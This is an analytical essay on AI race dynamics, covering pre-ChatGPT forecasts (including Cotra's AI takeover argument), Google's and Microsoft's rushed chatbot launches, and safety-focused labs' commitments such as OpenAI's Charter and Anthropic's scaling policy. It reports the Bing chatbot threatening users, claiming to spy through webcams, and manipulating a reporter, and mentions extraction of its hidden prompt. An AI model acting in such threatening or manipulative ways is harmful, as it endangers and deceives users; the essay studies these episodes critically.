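In the story, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have similar giant models by 2022, and companies turn such models into chatbots that are fun but unreliable. In 2023 the hype is "insane". Investors pour money into startups whose products mostly don't work yet, and the largest models earn back their training costs within about a year. In 2024 companies stop training much bigger models, but only because they are busy improving and experimenting with the ones they have. The United States and China fight over computer chips with export controls and tariffs. By 2026 chip factories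 can't keep up with demand.

In Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, the developers never pause or agree on limits, and he doesn't treat this as something that needs explaining. However, he never calls the situation a race between developers.

He also made fairly specific forecasts about how people would respond when something went wrong. If a chatbot trained to keep conversations going started stalling for time, its developers would adjust its training goal. If a chatbot offended people and they complained online, the company would change the training until it said the right things. He expected researchers to find in 2025 that some AI systems would press a "kill all humans" button in certain tests. The press would cover it, but nobody would be very shocked, because other tests would give the opposite result and people could find evidence for almost any conclusion.

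This looks a lot like the patching Bergal had asked about, but the faults companies patch in the story are mostly harmless. A developer that quickly patches bad manners in a chatbot might still be more careful with a system that could kill people.

Kokotajlo expected events to depart from his story quickly. Years later he told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the story had never been a prediction in the sense of being confident about every detail. In a note added after ChatGPT came out, he said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, but the version available in 2021 ends with chatbots discussing their feelings.

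### What happens if companies race

In July 2022 Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagined companies that behave much worse than Shah expected. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, as Carlsmith did. She argued that AI systems would more likely than not take over the world if three assumptions held:

- Companies race forward, training the most powerful models they can, without stopping before the models could defeat all of humanity.
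- A familiar method of training, in which people reward a model for doing well on many different tasks, is enough to produce AI that can do science on its own.
- Companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra said that she made the first and third assumptions to find out what would happen without special precautions, not because she believed them. She wanted people to then be able to discuss which precautions would help. Her "more likely than not" therefore doesn't show how likely she thought a race was.

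Cotra gave her own opinion about that separately, without a number. Many safety researchers hoped that companies would push ahead until they reached a dangerous zone and then pause to be more careful, but she was substantially less optimistic. If enormously powerful AI was possible, she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try to build it quickly, and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to get there first. She thought that people across the world might be able to coordinate, but only after a lot of preparation, and more easily if they agreed about the danger.

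Cotra also explained how a company could race without being indifferent to safety. Customers and regulators will notice if a model insults people or deletes their files, so a company has to fix such faults before it can sell the model. Ordinary training with human feedback may be enough to fix them. The company's managers could then sincerely believe they were being responsible, even though they had done almost nothing about the risk of an AI takeover, which many of them didn't seem to consider likely.

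I think this possibility is more troubling than recklessness because it undermines Shah's main argument. Shah expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, but that would motivate them only if they believed extinction was a real possibility. If the model passes every test they care about, they may see no reason to stop.

### No alarm that everyone can hear

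Shah and Christiano both counted on people responding to evidence of danger. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) had given a reason to doubt that people would. It describes a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing. In later versions, students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

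Yudkowsky attributes this to the fear of looking foolish. Each student glances at the others, sees calm faces and stays calm too. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm solves this problem because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

He argued in the essay that AGI would have no such alarm, and that people will have to act without one or not act at all. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his view that if people don't act without an alarm, at best they will start too late to help much, and on average they will do nothing until "it's essentially over".

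The essay is mainly about when researchers should start working on alignment, and it doesn't predict a race between companies. But the same problem could prevent an agreement between them. Suppose the heads of three companies are each privately alarmed by a test result. If each thinks the other two are unconcerned, each has a reason to keep going. They need to know that the others are worried too, and they won't learn that from a result they all interpret in private.

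I don't think the smoke experiment is much use as a forecast of how AI developers will behave, because the students had only a few minutes and were trying to look calm. AI developers have years, and they can publish their concerns or ask each other about them. The experiment shows only that a group can ignore a danger that most of its members would act on alone.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic. In an April post about facing death with dignity, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. In June he published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, in which he argued that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger. He expected computing power to keep getting cheaper and better algorithms to keep spreading, so that several other developers would be able to build something equally dangerous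 within a couple of years of the first. He thought only a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would prevent this.

These posts came out months before ChatGPT. The companies' later conduct could have done little to disappoint someone who already expected developers to make no serious effort and thought that even a serious effort by the leaders wouldn't be enough.

### What the forecasts covered

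| Forecast or hope | Form | Systems it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind working without rivals | A wish, recalled in 2023 | Everything on the way to AGI |
| Asilomar's principle | A norm | All AI |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | A general claim about how people respond to warnings | AI in the years before AGI |
| Christiano, 2018–2021 | An estimate of lost value, with no firm view on agreements | AI near the danger point |
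| Shah, 2019 | A probability, with a separate argument about competition | AI near the danger point |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | A scenario | Chatbots and assistants |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | A confident prediction without a number | AGI |
| Cotra, 2022 | A conditional claim, plus a doubt about pausing | AI that could take over the world |

Only Kokotajlo described in any detail how companies would behave while selling chatbots. Shah could have expected a scramble over early products and still expected the same companies to become careful once their systems could kill people. The scramble counts against him only if companies' habits carry over from harmless systems to dangerous ones. That seems likely to some extent, since the same managers would be in charge and face many of the same rivals. But fear for their own lives would be a new motive, and the one Shah was relying on.

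None of these people gave a probability that developers would race or fail to coordinate. Carlsmith's 2021 figures come closest, but his 65% for the deployment premise mixes what companies would choose with what their systems would do. Shah's 90% combines his views on gradual progress, the nature of AI systems and developers' good sense, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

Several of the optimists said in advance what might change their minds. Shah told AI Impacts that he could learn from case studies of how people had handled new technologies, and from how AI researchers dealt with the problems in front of them. Christiano mentioned watching how well the relevant institutions solved similar problems, and Gleave said he would worry more if he saw more of an arms race. If any of them became more pessimistic because of what companies did after ChatGPT, they would be relying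 on a kind of evidence they had named beforehand.

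## The race that followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had more than a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million a month by the spring. Because it answered questions directly instead of returning a page of links, it looked like a threat to Google's $149 billion search business. Microsoft had a much smaller search engine, Bing, and a partnership with OpenAI.

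| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Microsoft begins testing GPT-4, OpenAI's next model |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's founders and executives meet to review its AI plans |
| January 23, 2023 | Microsoft announces a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
| February 6 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| February 7 | Microsoft launches a preview of the new Bing |
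| February 17 | Microsoft limits the length of Bing chats |
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 21 | Google opens Bard to some users |
| April 20 | Google announces the merger of its two main AI laboratories |
| December 6 | Google launches Gemini, its answer to GPT-4 |

If competition lowers caution, companies should have started taking risks after ChatGPT that they had refused to take before. Google fits this pattern fairly well, but Microsoft fits less well because it was already in a hurry before ChatGPT came out.

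### Google's change of mind

Google had built chatbots before OpenAI released one. It announced Meena in 2020 but thought it too risky to release, according to people who spoke to the New York Times for an April 2023 report (available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). From August 2022, Google let the public try a later chatbot, LaMDA, but only in a limited version.

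Embarrassing releases had made other companies careful. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016 after users got it to write racist messages. Meta pulled Galactica, a tool for summarizing science, after three days in November 2022. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the public had found another of the company's chatbots boring "because it was made safe", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*.

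The New York Times reported in January 2023, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared a "code red" a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, came back to review the company's AI strategy. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. An internal presentation described a fast-track review process, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. Google also planned to find ways for development teams to do their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release.

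Google was speeding up even though it had found in its own analysis that its tools for detecting hateful, sexual or violent content were behind OpenAI's. It lowered its standards more for some products than for others. Accuracy and safety were priorities for the planned search chatbot, while for other products Google aimed to curb problems such as hate and misinformation rather than prevent them.

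Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI* notes that Pichai later denied having declared a code red. But the Green Lane and the plan to recalibrate risk are better evidence than the phrase "code red". Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of senior executives that releasing AI was the company's priority and that they should "get in line". Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, gave that account in a recording the Times reviewed. Some executives said they would still keep up safety standards. Quartz later reported that Google had given its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

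This is the best evidence from the period that competition lowered caution. Within a few months, the company went from holding chatbots back to rushing one out. The technology was similar, and the main change was a rival's success.

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced her out, doubts that the earlier restraint had much to do with safety. She told the Washington Post that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. A chatbot's single answer would leave less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer was harmful. Google had also blocked critical research, which a company worried mainly about safety would have had less reason to do. It stopped Gebru and a colleague from publishing a paper on the dangers of language models in 2020, and in January 2022 it refused to let another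 researcher publish a critical paper.

Gebru's explanation makes the change in 2022 less surprising, but it isn't reassuring. If Google was careful because it had little to gain from a launch, its caution was likely to disappear once it had a lot to lose by waiting.

### Microsoft was already in a hurry

Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. That summer Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decided that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, still before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups.

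So ChatGPT probably added to Microsoft's rush, but it can't have started it. Microsoft was competing with Google, which had dominated search for two decades. At the Bing launch on February 7, Nadella told reporters, "The race starts today", according to Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*. In an interview with The Verge that week, he said he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bove (2023) reported the challenge in Fortune.

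Nadella also talked about responsibility that day. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'* that he wanted AI to follow human preferences and social norms. A company can want its product to be well behaved and also want to release it before a competitor's, but these goals conflict when testing finds a problem that would take months to fix.

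Google had announced Bard the day before, for a small group of trusted testers, and promised to open it to the public "in the coming weeks", according to TechCentral. Its advertisement showed Bard claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, but a telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. On February 8, after the press noticed the error, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Anyone who knew the subject could have caught this small mistake, which suggests that Google had prepared the announcement in a rush.

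Investors punished Google for looking careless as well as for looking slow, so competition also gave it some reason to be careful, but only about errors that investors could see.

### The Bing chatbot's threats

Within days of the launch, people with access to the new Bing were posting bizarre conversations. *Bing Unbound* collected several. The chatbot told a reporter from The Verge that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their webcams. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other.

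Some of the messages were hostile. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's hidden instructions. When he asked what it thought of him, it replied that its rules were more important than not harming him. It told another user that it didn't care whether they were dead or alive.

The chatbot had no access to anybody's webcam and couldn't have carried out its threats. A language model produces likely continuations of a text, and an angry message is a likely continuation of many arguments. The threats therefore aren't good evidence that the chatbot planned to hurt anyone, though they are good evidence that Microsoft had failed to make it behave as intended.

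Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the system sent the user's message to a language model together with the recent conversation, relevant search results and a set of written instructions. Separate programs checked for content such as violence or hate speech. The model was a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released under its own name five weeks later.

It is less clear how Microsoft trained the model to hold a conversation, because the company hasn't published enough about it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Outside observers suspected that the Bing model had received little or none of this and had mostly learned from sample conversations, which would explain why it was so much ruder than ChatGPT.

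The Bing episode is evidence about Microsoft's conduct as well as about how hard alignment is. ChatGPT had come out ten weeks earlier, and it hardly ever threatened people unless they worked at provoking it. Microsoft therefore released Bing's chatbot when a politer one was clearly possible.

Microsoft also received warnings from OpenAI about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI reportedly wanted more training first, to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers. A November 2022 post on a Microsoft support forum appears to show an early version of the chatbot telling a user that it was futile to complain to its creator. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, said afterwards that the company had tested earlier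 versions in India and Indonesia for a year without a single complaint of this kind. The forum post suggests there was at least one, though his team may not have seen it.

The tests in India raise a more serious problem. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft denied this, then admitted it. According to Madhyamam, the two companies had set up the board jointly and OpenAI had advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the incident among the reasons OpenAI's directors briefly fired Altman in November 2023.

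The India test matters more than the threats for estimating the risk of catastrophe. The threats show that Microsoft missed or underrated a fault, which even a careful company might do. In India, Microsoft apparently skipped a check meant to catch such faults. This happened in 2022, so it can hardly have been a panicked response to ChatGPT.

Microsoft tested the system before launch. Its staff and OpenAI's began trying to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4 in late summer 2022. Microsoft later built a program that simulated a user, held large numbers of conversations with Bing and had GPT-4 label the harmful answers. Parakhin said his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and familiar kinds of harmful content. The tests apparently weren't designed to check whether the chatbot would take offense.

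About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-written answers were positive. It acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or respond in a tone the company hadn't intended. Two days later, in another post with the same heading, the company announced a cap of five questions per session and 50 per day. It said most people found their answer within five questions, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

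Before ChatGPT, Bergal had asked whether developers would repair a faulty system or patch the symptom and put it back into use. The cap was a patch that ended most conversations before they could go wrong, without making the model any less prone to threaten people. This was a sensible response for a chatbot that could insult people but not attack them, though it would be alarming if a company handled a dangerous system the same way.

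### Reviewers who wanted to wait

In March 2023, two members of Gennai's group at Google evaluated the risks of Bard and recommended blocking its release. Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people familiar with the process. Google opened Bard to the public later that month.

Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to release it. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks to the document. Nobody has published both versions, so outsiders can't check her claim. Even on Gennai's account, the people who studied the risks most closely had no say in the launch.

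Five current and former Microsoft employees said the company didn't consistently enforce its responsible AI guidelines. Ethics experts working on the chatbot asked what data OpenAI had trained its systems on and didn't get an answer, according to three people involved. After the launch, the remaining members of the ethics team recorded their worries that users could become dependent on the chatbot or mistake it for a person. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March. Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at the company, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that key people had access to the training data.

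That same month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run just because it started first, sometimes by a matter of weeks.

These reports rest largely on anonymous employees, and employees who were overruled are more likely than others to talk to reporters. But the Times spoke to 15 current and former employees and saw internal documents, and neither company denied that some of its reviewers had objected. Both companies probably launched sooner than some of their own experts wanted.

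It doesn't follow that they knowingly accepted a risk of catastrophe. The objections that became public were about false statements, disinformation, harassment and emotional dependence. Google's presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. A manager could overrule all these objections while believing, correctly, that a 2023 chatbot wouldn't destroy the world. Schillace's rule wouldn't excuse ignoring a catastrophe either, because nobody could fix one later.

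OpenAI did look for more serious dangers. Before releasing GPT-4, it hired a varied group of outsiders to attack the model and find out, among other things, whether it would give dangerous scientific advice. Some of their findings were alarming, and OpenAI used them to keep dangerous answers out of the released version, according to Murgia (2023) in the Financial Times. OpenAI had a working version of GPT-4 by the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, despite the excitement over ChatGPT.

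### The companies' defense

Neither company accepted that it had traded safety for speed. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, and that it continued to test its AI to make sure it was "helpful and safe". Sissie Hsiao, who managed Bard, later told Wired that Google had wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

Microsoft argued that laboratory testing was not enough. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The company used a waiting list to limit how many people could do harm or be harmed while it learned. In May, Microsoft (2023) still credited this approach for its success.

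This argument is reasonable and resembles Rohin Shah's hope that developers would learn from small failures. Bing failed publicly and harmlessly, and Microsoft responded within ten days.

But the argument works only if everybody survives the first serious failure. It also works better if the company learns a general lesson, such as "our tests missed a kind of failure we hadn't thought of, so we should expect others", rather than a much narrower one, such as "long conversations confuse the model".

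### What Microsoft gained by moving first

Schillace was wrong about search. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft had put $13 billion into its partnership with OpenAI and gained very little of the search market. By the end of the year, Nadella was calling his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Microsoft would probably have lost almost nothing in that market by delaying Bing a few months to make it less hostile.

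The strategy worked better in cloud computing. Meyer (2023) reported in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* that Microsoft's cloud business grew 29%, partly because customers wanted its AI features, while Google's grew 22%. OpenAI, which had released the first popular chatbot, kept its lead for years. Being early therefore helped OpenAI a lot, but a difference of weeks didn't decide the race in the way Schillace had feared.

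Google caught up by merging its two main AI research groups. On April 20, 2023, it announced that DeepMind, which had kept some independence, would combine with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. Pichai said the merger would speed up progress and make it safer. Some of the people who had hoped that DeepMind would develop AI slowly and without rivals now saw it take charge of Google's response to ChatGPT.

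The unit's first big product was Gemini. Google launched it in phases, starting with the two less capable versions, as Liedtke and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The most capable version followed in February 2024, after further safety checks. Google was still racing, but it no longer released everything as soon as it could.

### Testing times after 2023

OpenAI and Microsoft had more than six months to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Members of OpenAI's safety team said they had squeezed testing of GPT-4o into a single week to meet its May 2024 launch date, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). In their letter, Warren and Trahan quoted a former employee who called the work "rushed and not very solid."

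Sun Journal printed a different account from an OpenAI representative, who said the team had rehearsed for weeks and lined up testers in several cities. If the tests had found anything alarming, the representative said, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version that the team had already checked. GPT-4o was also only modestly more capable than earlier models, so it arguably needed less testing than GPT-4. The fall from six months to one week overstates how much less careful OpenAI had become, but the launch date seems to have determined how long the tests could last.

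In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out in April that Google had promised to publish such information under a G7 code of conduct in 2023 and again at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google published a card later that month. The delay kept outsiders from judging the safety tests while people were already using the model, though it doesn't prove that the tests themselves were late or short.

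In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff because Google's Gemini 3 was gaining ground, and promised a new reasoning model the following week (Fortune, 2025). The memo shows that a rival's progress was setting OpenAI's priorities, much as ChatGPT had set Google's in 2022. It doesn't show that OpenAI cut its testing short, since the model may have been nearly finished anyway.

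The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Google (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind that must approve each new model before release. This is more formal than the process around Bard, but Google doesn't state how long the reviewers get. In June Altman urged Congress to reject a system of government approval for new models and to fund testing instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, including pre-deployment evaluations and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such rules would also bind OpenAI's American competitors, so the company could support them without expecting to fall behind.

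By the end of October OpenAI also had a "model pause" in place. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to keep it until there was independent oversight. The pause seems inconsistent with the idea that competition makes every release faster than the last. But OpenAI could end it whenever it liked, which is why the lawmakers asked for a promise.

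## Safety-focused companies at the frontier

By 2023 all three safety-focused developers, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were building frontier models. Some observers found this more discouraging than the haste at Microsoft and Google, because they had hoped the people most worried about AI risk would hold back.

The companies have a reason for building what they fear. The details vary, but the argument usually has four premises:

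1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it.
2. Useful safety research, and influence over other developers, require frontier models.
3. One more careful company speeds its rivals up only a little.
4. When the danger is near, the company will spend its lead on safety, or stop.

The case for safety-focused companies at the frontier doesn't require every premise to be certain, since a large gain in safety could outweigh the harm from some extra speed. But a company that speeds up the race and never slows down has probably made things worse, so the case depends heavily on whether the company eventually slows down.

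### "It will happen anyway"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when many groups can build powerful AI, how they build it matters a great deal. He thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A careful company can at least make its own systems safer and show others how to do the same.

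Nobody knows what the other developers would have done without a safety-focused company at the frontier. A new company shows investors that catching up with the leader is possible, and it gives existing developers another rival. It also trains people who may leave to start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote in late 2022 that creating DeepMind and OpenAI had been a bad idea, though he didn't think it was always wrong to start such a company.

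This premise was much weaker in 2010, when DeepMind's founders could have used it, than in 2021, when Anthropic's founders did. By 2021 several rich companies were training large models and would have continued without Anthropic. But DeepMind and OpenAI, themselves safety-focused companies, had done a lot to make the premise true.

### Why the models have to be the best ones

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

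This view has some merit. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on that statement, Scott Alexander points out that an alignment researcher in the 1970s could have learned nothing useful from industrial robot arms. In 2023, researchers could study how to stop a chatbot from saying bad words, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons, because no AI could invent them yet.

However, the alignment researchers Alexander had talked to said they already had enough work. More advanced models would probably help them, but they would rather understand the current ones before the next generation arrived. One of them thought the argument for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The argument also supports access to the best models for researchers, but researchers would not need to work for a company that trains those models if developers gave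 outsiders access.

The case that safety-focused companies influence other developers is stronger. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure makes others copy it. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few employees have done so.

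In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models were. When it announced a later version, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had since required companies to publish such frameworks.

But OpenAI had the most capable model in 2023, so Anthropic managed this without having the lead. Amodei accepts in a footnote that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. A company may need to be near the frontier for its rivals to take notice, but that is a weaker claim than Anthropic's 2026 comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the comment in a list of criticisms, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,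 reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better.

### How much one company adds to the speed

Critics of OpenAI complained that it was "burning timeline", or using up the years left for alignment research. By this argument, even a harmless chatbot could increase the risk. Alexander illustrates this with Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. In 2022 its users expected superintelligence around 2043, which left about twenty years to learn how to control it. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which left eight. Alexander thought they had probably overreacted, and the change in forecasts isn't evidence of how much OpenAI sped up progress.

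OpenAI answered that releasing weaker systems early gives people time to adapt and governments time to write rules. It said this also lets everyone learn from mistakes while the stakes are low, instead of having one chance to get things right. This is a good argument for small steps, but Alexander replied that it supports releasing one system, waiting until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot within ten weeks, with GPT-4 soon to follow.

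Some people found the case more persuasive after ChatGPT than before. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a forum post, said that early release now seemed "less crazy". It argued that other companies would have started to catch up whenever such a model appeared, and that this might have been worse later, when more computing power was available.

Alexander guessed at two more reasons OpenAI might have for hurrying, though he hadn't asked the company:

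- If researchers find the most efficient methods now, further progress will depend on building ever larger computers, which is slow and easy to notice. If they wait, a fairly clever AI might discover those methods itself and improve very suddenly.
- At some point an AI may do something frightening, such as killing a few people, and governments may respond. It would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before.

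In both cases, hurrying now is supposed to lengthen the dangerous period later. This is a bad trade if the later period grows only a little or people waste it.

Anthropic at first tried to limit its effect on the race. It had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but used it for research instead of releasing it. In its core views on AI safety, published in March 2023, the company said it generally didn't publish work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress. This statement about publishing and timing was not a promise never to build the best model. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it said beat its competitors on most of the usual tests.

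It is hard to tell whether Anthropic sped up the race. Very few companies were close to OpenAI in 2023, so one more strong competitor could have made OpenAI work noticeably harder. But releasing a product three months early doesn't bring dangerous AI three months closer, because the research would have continued privately without the release.

By 2026 it was difficult to argue that safety-focused companies were speeding up AI only slightly. Amodei writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list, which includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call that autumn for the industry to slow down. Business on that scale still speeds up AI, though his reply may clear him of hypocrisy.

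He also said that Anthropic no longer stays behind because he had learned repeatedly that the race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier. So Anthropic now defends the speed it adds to AI development as necessary for its influence, and no longer relies much on the claim that it adds none.

### Spending the lead later

Alexander reconstructs part of the argument with an example in which careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. The careful developers can slow down for two years before the others catch up, and they can choose when to do it. Slowing down just before dangerous AI appears would give researchers two extra years with the models that matter, rather than with today's weak ones. On this reasoning, the careful developers should go at full speed until then to preserve their lead.

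A simple formula shows what this requires. Suppose that by joining the race a company brings dangerous AI forward by *a* years, and that it will have a lead of *L* years near the end. Let *v* be the value of a year of safety research at that point compared with a year now, and *p* the probability that the company keeps its lead and spends it on safety. Joining is worthwhile if

*p* × *v* × *L* > *a*.

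Say the company brings the danger forward by one year and late research is three times as valuable. (The numbers are invented.)

| Lead near the end | Probability needed that the company keeps it and spends it on safety |
|---|---|
| 2 years | more than 17% |
| 6 months | more than 67% |
| 3 months | not worthwhile even at 100% |

The length of the lead therefore matters a great deal, and Alexander doubted that anyone would have a long one. DeepMind had thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought it was establishing one, but at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had something comparable within months of its GPT models. Small startups also produced their own versions of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, within a few months of its release. OpenAI's alarm about Google's Gemini 3 in December 2025 suggests that leads were still short almost three years after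 he wrote.

A short lead could become more valuable if AI systems take over most AI research, because three months might then bring as much progress as two years do now. But the company would have to stop when it had the most to lose by stopping.

Alexander also doubted that the companies would do their part. Those that had shortened the time left before advanced AI would have to become "model citizens" and use their lead for safety instead of selling lucrative products. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps drilling until then. Even if such a company were sincere, it might keep concluding that the threat had not yet arrived.

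Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had a similar worry. In the post that Bensinger wrote for them, they praised OpenAI for publishing an alignment plan, though they disagreed with it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Their example of an inadequate plan was to build AGI and trust the company to be especially conscientious once it succeeded.

The best evidence of how a company will act in the final stage of the AI race is its written promises and how it has treated them as that stage has approached.

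### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

This promise would be very valuable because it would turn a close race into a single project with no serious rival. In February 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause, along with a cap on its investors' returns, as evidence that it had the right incentives.

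Alexander called it a great start but asked who would decide whether another project had a better-than-even chance, what counted as AGI, and which projects were safety-conscious. He suggested that OpenAI should publish firmer triggers in advance, so that nobody could change them later.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles, and Euronews (2026) noticed that they omitted the Charter's promise to step aside. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. On that view, helping one rival build AGI first makes little sense, but Altman was explaining why OpenAI talked less about AGI, not why the new principles left out the promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact.

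It isn't clear whether the promise still holds. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious rival, and OpenAI has kept competing with it. But OpenAI could say that Anthropic wasn't ahead, or wasn't close enough to AGI, and the clause is too vague for anyone to prove otherwise. For that reason, the promise probably never restrained OpenAI much.

OpenAI also rewrote its mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions from different years and found that in 2024 the company cut the statement from several sentences to one and dropped the word "safely". The remaining sentence gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the change to the company's restructuring into a for-profit business. The missing word is weaker evidence than the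 missing promise, because the mission statement never committed OpenAI to any particular action.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more detailed commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A level 3 model would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or show early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Each higher level requires stricter protection against theft and misuse.

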